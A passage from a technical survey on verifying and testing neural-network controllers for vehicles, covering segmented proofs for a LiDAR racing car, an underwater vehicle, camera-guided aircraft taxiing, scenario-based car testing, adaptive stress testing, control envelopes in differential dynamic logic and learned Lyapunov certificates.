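The 2020 proof covers one turn. Extending it to a whole lap would take many more control steps, and the over-approximation would grow with each. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by splitting the track into five kinds of segment: a straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and sharper 120-degree left and right turns.

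Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof must show that the car gets from every state in the entry region to the exit region without coming too close to a wall, and that every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next. Then the car can safely drive any sequence of segments, however long, because it leaves each segment in a state that the proof for the next one covers.

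An algorithm finds suitable regions by simulating the car and adjusting the regions whenever a run contradicts them. The entry region it found is 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, allows the heading to vary by about a third of a degree in total, and fixes the speed at 2.4 metres per second. Every kind of segment has the same entry region, with a corresponding exit region at the far end, so each exit region matches the next segment's entry region.

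Additional networks use the LiDAR distances to predict which segment the car is in, then select a steering network. The predictions are sometimes wrong, for example when a sharp turn is still too far away to distinguish from a straight. The proof covers the combined controller, including these mistakes.

Straight segments need a different argument because they can have any length above a minimum. The car may drift slightly out of a chosen region and then steer back. Ivanov and colleagues therefore prove that the car reaches a set of states and, from there, keeps returning to that set while moving forward.

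Dividing the track into segments also helped with training. The researchers tried to train a single network to drive one whole example track, but none of the networks they tried, with up to 256 neurons per layer, completed a lap safely. The segmented controller needed only two steering networks with 64 neurons per layer, one for each angle of right turn. It mirrors them for left turns and uses the 90-degree network on straights.

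The amount of computation needed for verification no longer depends on the length of the track, but it is still large. Each of the four turns took 1,000 separate runs averaging 6 to 12 hours. Together they took about 36,500 processor-hours, or 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if every core stays busy. Most of this comes from a delay in switching networks. The controller acts only every tenth of a second, so the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before it can switch. When the researchers ignored this delay, they had one fewer uncertain quantity to account for. Each turn then took only 20 runs, and the total for all four fell by a factor of about 175, to about 208 processor-hours.

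Adding a sixth kind of segment would require retraining the networks that recognise segments. Those networks are part of the controller in every proof, so the first five kinds would need to be verified again, in addition to the sixth.

The proof also assumes hallways 1.5 metres wide, constant throttle, no other vehicles and 21 LiDAR rays that always return the correct distance. The researchers evaluated the method on a simulation of the car. Splitting the track removes the limit on its length, but the proof still doesn't account for the missing rays that caused the crashes in 2020.

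### A robot that always faces the same way

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, had already verified a LiDAR-guided robot, but only in numerical simulations. They model the sensor by dividing the workspace into regions. Within a region, each ray hits the same wall wherever the robot is, and the ray's length changes linearly with the robot's position. The robot's motion is also linear and its network uses ReLUs, so a solver can work through the ReLUs' possible on-off patterns and compute which starting positions are safe.

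This works because, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, the LiDAR's orientation never changes. The cosine in the formula for a ray's length is therefore constant. On a car that turns, the cosine varies with the heading and the distances are no longer linear, so the racing car needed a different LiDAR model and a different kind of solver. Even for the same robot, a new floor plan requires a new division into regions, although an algorithm can produce one quickly.

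### From cars to an underwater vehicle

The racing-car research was part of Assured Autonomy, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to develop ways of assuring the safety of vehicles with learned components. The programme is a useful test of transfer because it deliberately covered aircraft, land vehicles and underwater vehicles. A group at Vanderbilt University worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other structures on the seabed.

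The group's main tool was NNV, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also used on ACAS Xu. It represents sets of states as star sets, which are like zonotopes except that their factors can be limited by any list of linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. This suits ReLU networks because when some inputs in a set switch a neuron on and others switch it off, NNV can split the set in two by adding one inequality to each part. As with zonotopes, the commands share their factors with the states that produced them.

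Researchers had already applied NNV to cars as well as aircraft. *NNV* (2020) presents the tool with two case studies, ACAS Xu and adaptive cruise control. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses it to verify an emergency braking system, with a linear model of the car fitted to data from the driving simulator CARLA.

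Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied the same approach to an underwater vehicle. The specification requires the vehicle to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of an obstacle, a box with 1-metre sides. They started from a detailed simulator that was too complex to verify, so they replaced almost everything except the controller.

| Part of the simulated vehicle | Replacement in the proof |
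| --- | --- |
| Forward-looking sonar | A network with seven layers of 10 ReLUs |
| Controller, a network with two layers of 32 ReLUs | None, the same network |
| Nonlinear scaling of the controller's output | A network with 50 ReLUs |
| Low-level controller and vehicle motion | A linear model with eight state variables, fitted to simulator data |

The method transferred from a car to an underwater vehicle, but only after substantial new modelling and an extension of the algorithm to handle three networks in a row.

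NNV proved the vehicle safe in three of four scenarios, over 24 to 30 seconds. Each proof covers little more than a single trajectory, because the initial set allows each state variable to vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. The fourth scenario, in which the vehicle starts 17 metres from the obstacle and heads towards it, was inconclusive, possibly in part because of a typing error. One range in the initial set listed for that scenario is about 440 times as wide as the others, apparently because a minus sign is missing. If the program used the range as printed, the computed set would have been much larger than intended.

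The guarantee may not even transfer back to the simulator. In a validation run, the linear model's position was off by about 0.6 metres on average, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider small for a vehicle 2 metres long. But the proof doesn't add this error to the safety distance. If the vehicle's position refers to its midpoint, a vehicle pointing at a corner of the box from 2 metres away has only about 0.3 metres of clearance, so an error of 0.6 metres could mean a collision. In one scenario the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres away, so the error hardly matters there.

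Real sonar also produces something closer to an image than the two numbers this controller receives. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes another challenge from the Northrop Grumman project, which was to verify networks that label obstacles and pipes in sonar images of 100 by 512 pixels. That is an open-loop problem, whereas the closed-loop proof replaces the sonar with a small network that takes no images as input.

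The programme put learned components on real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the underwater team integrated its controller and assurance tools into a demonstration vehicle, which inspected a structure on the seabed without a map in much less time than before. On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road military vehicle, combining computer-checked proofs about models of the learned components with a monitor that measures how far the vehicle deviates from those models. Such a monitor could in principle detect that a proof's assumptions no longer hold, and so addresses the weakness that the racing car exposed. DARPA does not give the number of runs or failures for either vehicle, so neither demonstration can be compared with the racing car's 10 crashes in 100 runs.

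## From a camera-guided aircraft on a taxiway to cars on a test track

The proofs about the racing car relied on a formula for the length of a laser ray, but no such formula exists for a camera image. Checking a controller that steers by camera therefore requires either a substitute for the camera that a verifier can analyse, or a method that looks for failures without proving that there are none. Researchers have tried both on aircraft taxiing. The task comes from TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for the same DARPA programme as the racing car (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple rule turns these two numbers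 into a steering angle.

### Why nobody can list the images

If a controller receives position and heading directly, its input set is easy to write down, for example "up to 10 metres from the centreline and up to 10 degrees off". If it receives camera images, the set would have to contain every image the camera could capture from those positions and headings. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that one would have to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. The image also depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the tarmac. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that no established method models the range of images a system might encounter.

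No controller can steer safely on every possible combination of pixel values, because some combinations are pure noise or show runways from the wrong place. The full set is also far too large to split up. The images in the taxiing study have only 8 by 16 pixels, but halving each pixel's range once gives 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38. The usual specification for image classifiers covers small changes to one photograph, which is manageable but leaves out shadows and skid marks.

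### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to produce the images. The controller they verified came from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). It performs the same task as Boeing's controller but is a much smaller network. The procedure had four steps.

1. They collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
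2. They trained a generator, a network that turns a position and a heading into an image, against a second network that tried to tell its images from the simulator's. The generator also takes two extra inputs, called latent variables, which stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so an ordinary verifier can bound its steering angle.
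4. They divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for collision avoidance.

The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start close to an edge and point outwards, which probably don't have time to turn. For all starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

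The theorem applies to a model in which an aircraft obeys two equations of motion and receives only images from the generator. In that model, the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts in any proved cell, whatever values the latent variables take between −0.8 and 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover a real camera, and Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. They had trained the generator with latent values from −1 to 1, but narrowed the range after finding odd artefacts in images near the limits. They left other weather and times of day for future work.

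To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, on a scale where turning one pixel from white to black counts as 1. They expected few exact matches, so strictly speaking, the proof doesn't even cover most of the simulator images the generator learned from. As a next step, they suggest verifying a margin of pixel noise around every generated image to try to close the gap. The guarantee would then transfer to the real aircraft if every real image fell within the margin, but nobody can check that for images the camera has not yet taken.

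### From the taxiway to a braking car

This analysis overestimated the reachable set for two reasons. It bounded the steering angle separately from the aircraft's state, which had also inflated the bounds in the lane-keeping example, and it rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the first error by analysing the equations of motion together with the network, and the second by chaining several control steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end.

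The researchers' first attempt failed because the steering equation contains a tangent, and α,β-CROWN's initial bounds were so loose that the tangent could become infinite. They switched to nnenum, which tracks the network's outputs exactly. With two chained steps, the final reachable set covered 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method. Computing time rose from 51 machine-hours for single steps to 3,955 for pairs. When the researchers made the problem harder by doubling the width and height of the cells, only the two-step analysis could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

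They then applied the method to a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped vehicle. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the colour version contains 24 times as many values as a taxiing image. The method transferred, but it needed a new generator. nnenum's exact analysis could not handle the larger networks, so the researchers went back to α,β-CROWN.

With single steps, the analysis proved no cells safe, even for a car 60 metres from the obstacle and almost at rest. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, a twentieth of a second. That is enough to touch the next cell, and rounding outwards then adds the cell's full 60-centimetre width. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Chaining two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, and the rest stayed undecided.

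Running the controller less often helped more than any improvement to the analysis. When it acted 10 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and at 5 times a second it fell to 3.5 per cent. The car moves further between steps, so rounding is smaller relative to its movement. However, the car also brakes slightly worse, and in simulations the lowest rate produced 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells. A designer who wants a proof may therefore be tempted to choose a less safe controller because it is easier to verify.

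The proof about the car also allows very little visual variation. According to the paper, the generator's four latent variables are drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each to within 0.01 of zero. If they are drawn that way, only about four in a billion random draws fall inside the verified range, so the proof covers little more than one picture of the obstacle for each distance.

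### One image per state, and scenes rebuilt from photographs

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, drop the latent variables. Their generator produces a single 96-by-96-pixel image for each state, and its training gives most weight to the pixels that influence the controller. They tested it for 20 steps on a car braking in the CARLA simulator and on three standard control tasks. The bounds on how well each system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has latent variables.

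They also measured how far a system controlled using generated images drifts from the same system controlled using the simulator's own images. The difference was less than 1 per cent of the state range on the three standard tasks but 4.45 per cent on the braking car. The proof covers only the system that uses generated images, and a generator that produces one image per state leaves out everything the state doesn't determine, including the light. The bounds are tighter partly because the proof covers a narrower range of conditions.

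Another approach computes the images from geometry instead of learning them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds the value of each pixel as objects in the scene move or turn, then carries those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real place or object that software has reconstructed from photographs as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs. For a range of camera positions and angles, the program computes the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take. Which blobs hide which others can change with the camera's position, and a bound that allowed every order could turn a pixel unrealistically white, so the program calculates for each pair of blobs whether one can cover the other.

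The program handles scenes with up to 750,000 blobs and runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method, which worked on scenes made of triangles. It is a better starting point for transferring guarantees than a learned generator, because its images come from a measured scene and the uncertainty has a physical meaning, such as a camera that may be 10 centimetres further to the right. But the experiments don't connect the images to a controller or a vehicle, and the bounds hold for the reconstructed scene, which may differ from the real place.

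### Looking for failures on the runway

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures in Boeing's own network using two tools, Scenic and VerifAI. Scenic is a programming language for describing situations and how likely each one is. Their Scenic program placed the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, at any time from 6 am to 6 pm, with rain in a third of the cases. VerifAI draws situations from such a program, runs each in a simulator and computes how far the run was from breaking the specification. It can use these scores to choose the next situation. Neither tool needs an input set of images or knowledge of the network's weights.

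Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started further out, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get that close and required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent.

The records of these runs also revealed the causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and where another runway crossed this one and interrupted the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, which puzzled the researchers because the images were bright. They noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They then repeated failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates,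 and every one succeeded, so the steering rule was not at fault.

Retraining on images from the same Scenic program raised the success rate to 82 per cent. A training set with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86 per cent, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs. The researchers say a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. These failures are still more useful than an inconclusive cell, because each comes with a time of day, a position and a picture that an engineer can look at.

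### The same search in front of a real car

VerifAI and Scenic also work for road vehicles. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used them to choose tests for a real car, a Lincoln running version 3.5 of the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a single situation in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, hesitates and then walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which leaves 40 centimetres in front of the bumper.

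About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a dummy on a moving platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had similar settings to unsafe cases, and two had been safe, as had all the cases with similar settings.

| Result in simulation | Closest distance, simulated | Track runs | Closest distance, track | Unsafe track runs |
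| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 |
| Safe | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 |

Of the 8 track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were unsafe again (62.5 per cent), and in one of those 5 the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe again (93.3 per cent). With only eight runs, the true share for unsafe cases could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths. But the simulation clearly helped to find dangerous tests, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

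Simulation and track tests agreed much less closely on distances than on verdicts. In one case, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across repeated runs. Some of the variation arose because a person with a timer had to start the dummy by hand. The software also contributed, since five repeats of an identical simulation produced five different paths.

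Replaying the six unsafe track runs suggested three kinds of fault. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four others, it kept switching between giving way and going first, and in the remaining one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A proof about the perception network alone would have addressed only the collision.

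Fremont and colleagues also measured what would be needed for a guarantee to transfer from the simulator to the track. The Skorokhod distance between two trajectories is roughly the largest mismatch in position or timing under their best alignment. If someone could prove an upper bound on that distance for all runs, a safety result from simulation would hold on the track if the safety margin were widened by that bound. For the four re-simulated track runs, the distance was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. Even the safest of the seven simulated cases had cleared the 2.5-metre limit by only 3.45 metres, so none would pass if the margin were widened by even the smallest of those distances. The researchers conclude that their simulator isn't yet accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car.

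### From near mid-air collisions to a pedestrian crossing

Adaptive stress testing originated in aircraft collision avoidance. Its developers were on the team that validated ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, and received prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), they searched for the most likely ways two or three simulated aircraft could have a near mid-air collision, compared the prototypes with the older system, and gave the results to the ACAS X developers.

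The method keeps the controller fixed and uses reinforcement learning to control everything that would normally be random, such as sensor noise or what other people do. The learning algorithm receives a penalty for each unlikely event it uses and a very large one if the run ends without a failure. In the basic version, the penalty for an event with probability p is −log p. The penalties in a run then add up to −log of the whole sequence's probability, so the failing run with the smallest total is the most likely failure. The simulator can remain a black box, since it only has to start a run, advance it by one step and report whether a failure has happened.

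Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search itself carried over, but they had to redefine almost everything it acts on:

- The algorithm now controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
- The probabilities come from a new model in which pedestrians on average walk straight on at a steady speed. Koren and colleagues admit that real pedestrians also respond to the car.
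- The failure is a collision with a pedestrian, and a run without one costs 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian. The second part tells the algorithm when it is getting close.

They also added a second search algorithm, deep reinforcement learning, alongside the tree search used for aircraft. They report that it needed less than 1 per cent as many simulation steps as the tree search, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios. In the third, it needed 800,000 steps, 43 per cent of the tree search's 1.85 million.

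Both algorithms found collisions in all three scenarios. In two, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it, and an engineer learns little from such collisions. In the third, the pedestrian kept walking and the car was at fault, because its driving rule ignored people until they had stepped into the road. The researchers knew the rule was unsafe and chose it to see whether the search would exploit the weakness, so the result is more a check of the method than a discovery about cars.

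The blameless collisions show a difference between the two sectors. Two distances were enough to define the event to search for with ACAS X, but a search for car collisions also needs a definition of who is responsible, which Koren and colleagues leave to future work. Without it, an algorithm looking for the most likely collision may keep returning collisions in which a pedestrian walks into a car.

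### When the search finds nothing

Search methods carried over between aircraft and cars with less effort than proofs did. For each vehicle, VerifAI needed a Scenic program and a connection to a suitable simulator, which comes close to tool transfer, and it could test a complete car with all its driving software. The proofs about camera images covered small networks and simple vehicle models. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues wrote that the best closed-loop verifiers still can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real applications. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) calls simulation essential for testing road vehicles because exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous.

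The conclusions we can draw from a search that finds no failure depend on how it chose its runs. If all 4,000 random runs of the taxiing aircraft had been safe, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 0.075 per cent, but only in the simulator and only if situations occurred as often as the Scenic program assumes. A guided search doesn't choose its runs at random, so it doesn't support even that limited estimate.

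Julian and colleagues ran the small taxiing network through 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud, and the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then used adaptive stress testing to look for changes to the images that would steer it off the taxiway. Searching over 128 separate pixels would have been impractical, so at each step the algorithm chose only how much any pixel could change. The verifier Marabou then computed which image within that limit would alter the steering most.

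The aircraft left the taxiway after 26 images when changes were limited to 2.8 per cent of the brightness range. On the scale that Katz and colleagues used for their generator, a change of that size measures at most 0.32, less than a third of the value for turning a single pixel from white to black. A generator whose images differ this little from the real ones could therefore still hide a failure, at least if the errors fell in the worst places. The search found no failure with a limit of 2.7 per cent, but a longer search or a different starting position might have found one.

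## Proofs with no time limit, for aircraft and for road vehicles

A car may follow others for hours, but the cruise-control proofs in the 2026 competition cover only five seconds, and the computed sets tend to grow over longer horizons. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead prove, once for each plant, which actions are safe in each state, without tracking the car over time. A computer then checks that the network always picks one of those actions. If it does, the car is safe on a trip of any length.

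### The set of safe actions

The proof about the plant uses differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about programs that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. A program in this logic can set a variable, choose freely between options, let differential equations run for some time, and repeat these steps any number of times. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. A person can build the proof interactively in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic.

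In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, w the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the follower's strongest braking. The controller picks an acceleration a at least once every T seconds, and the specification is that p stays above zero. Under full braking, the follower closes a further w²/(2B) before the two speeds match. It can therefore still avoid a collision as long as

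p > w²/(2B).

This condition is an invariant, meaning it holds at the start and every control step preserves it. By induction, it holds after any number of steps, so the proof has no time limit.

The control envelope is the set of actions that preserve the invariant. Full braking always belongs to it. Any other acceleration belongs to it if the gap will still be long enough when the controller next acts:

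p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the braking distance at the new closing speed. A further condition rules out the cars touching and separating again within one step.

Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and both the strongest braking and the strongest acceleration to 100. If the gap is 20 and the closing speed is 50, the braking distance is 12.5. If the follower coasts for one step, the gap shrinks to 15, which is still longer than the braking distance. If it accelerates at 100 instead, the gap shrinks to 14.5 and the closing speed rises to 60, which increases the braking distance to 18, more than the remaining gap. For the starting gap and speed, the envelope therefore contains every acceleration from −100 to just under 44.

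The paper gives no unit of distance. If distances are in metres, the follower brakes at about 10 g, while an ordinary road car can reach about 1 g. The proof leaves B and T as symbols, so it would also cover a realistic car, but the computer would have to check the network again with the new values.

### Checking the network against the envelope

A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. The open-loop property to check is that the network's output satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if this property holds, the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network. This is a limited form of guarantee transfer, from one controller to another on the same plant, and it avoids repeating the proof about the car's motion.

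But the formula contains squares, and verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou accept only linear constraints. The researchers' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight pieces, divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, and passes the resulting linear problems to nnenum. Some of the violations nnenum finds are false alarms caused by the straight pieces. No ReLU switches in a region around each violation, so the network is linear there, and an exact solver can check the original formula using only the network's inputs as variables. The car's network has only two inputs, compared with hundreds of neurons. This check makes the method complete as well as sound.

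The researchers trained two cruise-control networks, with 128 and 256 ReLUs. The checks, including those on a retrained version, took between 47 and 300 seconds on a laptop processor. The larger network failed, choosing an unsafe acceleration for about 3 per cent of its inputs. One simulated crash followed an unsafe choice at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Coasting for one step would leave a gap of 2.5, but the braking distance is 3.1, so the following car has to brake immediately, at 22 or more.

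Mosaic lists every region in which the network fails, so the researchers retrained the network by starting about 13 per cent of the new training runs inside those regions. They repeated this once. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 with a low relative speed, and they suggest an emergency-braking backup for those cases. The guarantee for a trip of any length therefore depends on both the network and the backup.

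Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools from the 2022 round of the control competition on 0.009 per cent of the states. Only NNV reached an answer, taking 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control step. The new method covered all the states in 124 seconds, not counting the human work on the envelope.

They then tried to use NNV to get a proof without a time limit by showing that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out nearby states, where a wrong action is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also "verified" the original network, which has known counterexamples.

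### Aircraft and an airship

For VerticalCAS, the simplified system that orders climbs and descents, the researchers reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for ACAS X. Each network has 270 ReLUs, the largest number they verified. They assumed an intruder in level flight, a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. Simple rewriting could have split the property for one network into as many as 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

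| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with an unsafe advisory | Hours to the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
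| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The exact solver was also needed because the linear approximation alone raised false alarms for the "do not climb" network and could not have shown that network was safe.

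The two safe results are limited in scope. The system switches between networks, so it can move from a safe one to one of the six unsafe ones. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict", so it would not detect a network that fails to warn at all. When the analysis allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search also found unsafe advisories for the two safe networks.

Their third case was an airship that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew 30,000 steps in simulation without a crash. The check then took 4.1 hours and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed counterexamples. The simulated wind was uniformly random, so the sequences of gusts that cause trouble almost never occurred. "Unsafe" here means that the network left the envelope, which can happen without a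 crash if the envelope is stricter than necessary.

### What each new machine needs

The same program ran on a car, an aircraft and an airship, so the tool, its logic and the theorem behind it all transfer. The envelope doesn't transfer, because it depends on braking distance for the car, on climb rates and vertical acceleration for the aircraft, and on the worst possible wind for the airship. The airship already had a proof in a related logic for games against an opponent, but Teuber and colleagues still had to translate it and prove the result again.

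Earlier proofs in the same logic also needed new conditions for each kind of machine. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel proved that a train stays within the stretch of track it is allowed to use. Their braking condition resembles the car's, with a fixed point in place of the vehicle ahead. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor let the leading car brake too, so they had to compare where the two cars would stop. Mitsch and colleagues dealt with moving obstacles in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017). A robot can't prevent a person from walking into it, so one of their guarantees is only that the robot will be standing still if that happens. These proofs share the basic physics of braking but differ in how they define safety and what they assume about everyone else.

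The human labour is needed once for each plant, rather than for each network. Once an envelope exists, a computer can check every retrained controller against it, which would suit a carmaker that updates its software often. But the envelope must use the same quantities as the network's inputs. The cruise-control envelope is defined in terms of gaps and speeds, so it can't directly constrain a network that receives camera images.

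### Certificates that a computer can learn

A person has to find the envelope, but a computer can learn a certificate. One kind, a Lyapunov function, proves that a system settles at a target state. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x. This number must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

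In the lane-keeping example, V(x) = x² works because the distance from the centre halves at each step, so V shrinks by three quarters. Checking this single step proves that the vehicle settles at the centre. For a plant that moves continuously, V must instead fall at a rate of at least κV.

A barrier function proves that a system never leaves a safe region. It is a function h(x) that is at least zero inside the region and negative outside. Wherever h is at least zero, its rate of change must be at least −αh for some positive number α. So the closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it can't fall any further. The braking condition has the same form, with h = p − w²/(2B), and full braking keeps h constant.

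α,β-CROWN can check both kinds of certificate. It works on boxes of states, but the shrinking condition has to hold only in a region where V is below some level ρ, and this region is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore restate the condition so that it applies to the whole box. For every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V shrinks enough and the next state is still in the box. The verifier treats the controller, the plant and V as one large function, bounds it, and splits the box wherever the bounds settle neither alternative. For a barrier function, the alternatives are that h is negative or that its rate of change is high enough.

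Close to the target, V and the amount by which it shrinks are both almost zero, so the bounds can't separate them. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove that the system enters it and stays there. They also check that the motion never points out of the box. Disturbances such as wind add variables to the box, which makes the problem larger.

### How many state variables by 2026

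In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified learned certificates in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Verifiers have since gone much further. The 2026 network competition included 12 certificate problems with two to six state variables. Each problem combined the plant, the controller and a safety certificate in one network. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

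A second benchmark required Lyapunov proofs for a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12, while no other tool proved any. But the benchmark's designers had replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs don't cover the original equations.

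*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact equations and handles up to ten state variables, though not with a neural network controller. Its certificate, V, is a ReLU network, which divides the states into regions where V is linear. Within each region, V is lowest at a corner, so the program only has to check the corners to prove that V is positive. V also has a constant slope within each region, so only the plant and its controller make the shrinking condition nonlinear. Hyperlyve lists all the regions, checks them in parallel, and uses any counterexamples to train V further.

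| System | State variables | Neural network controller | Learn and prove | Check only: Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 3,194 s | 143 s | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |
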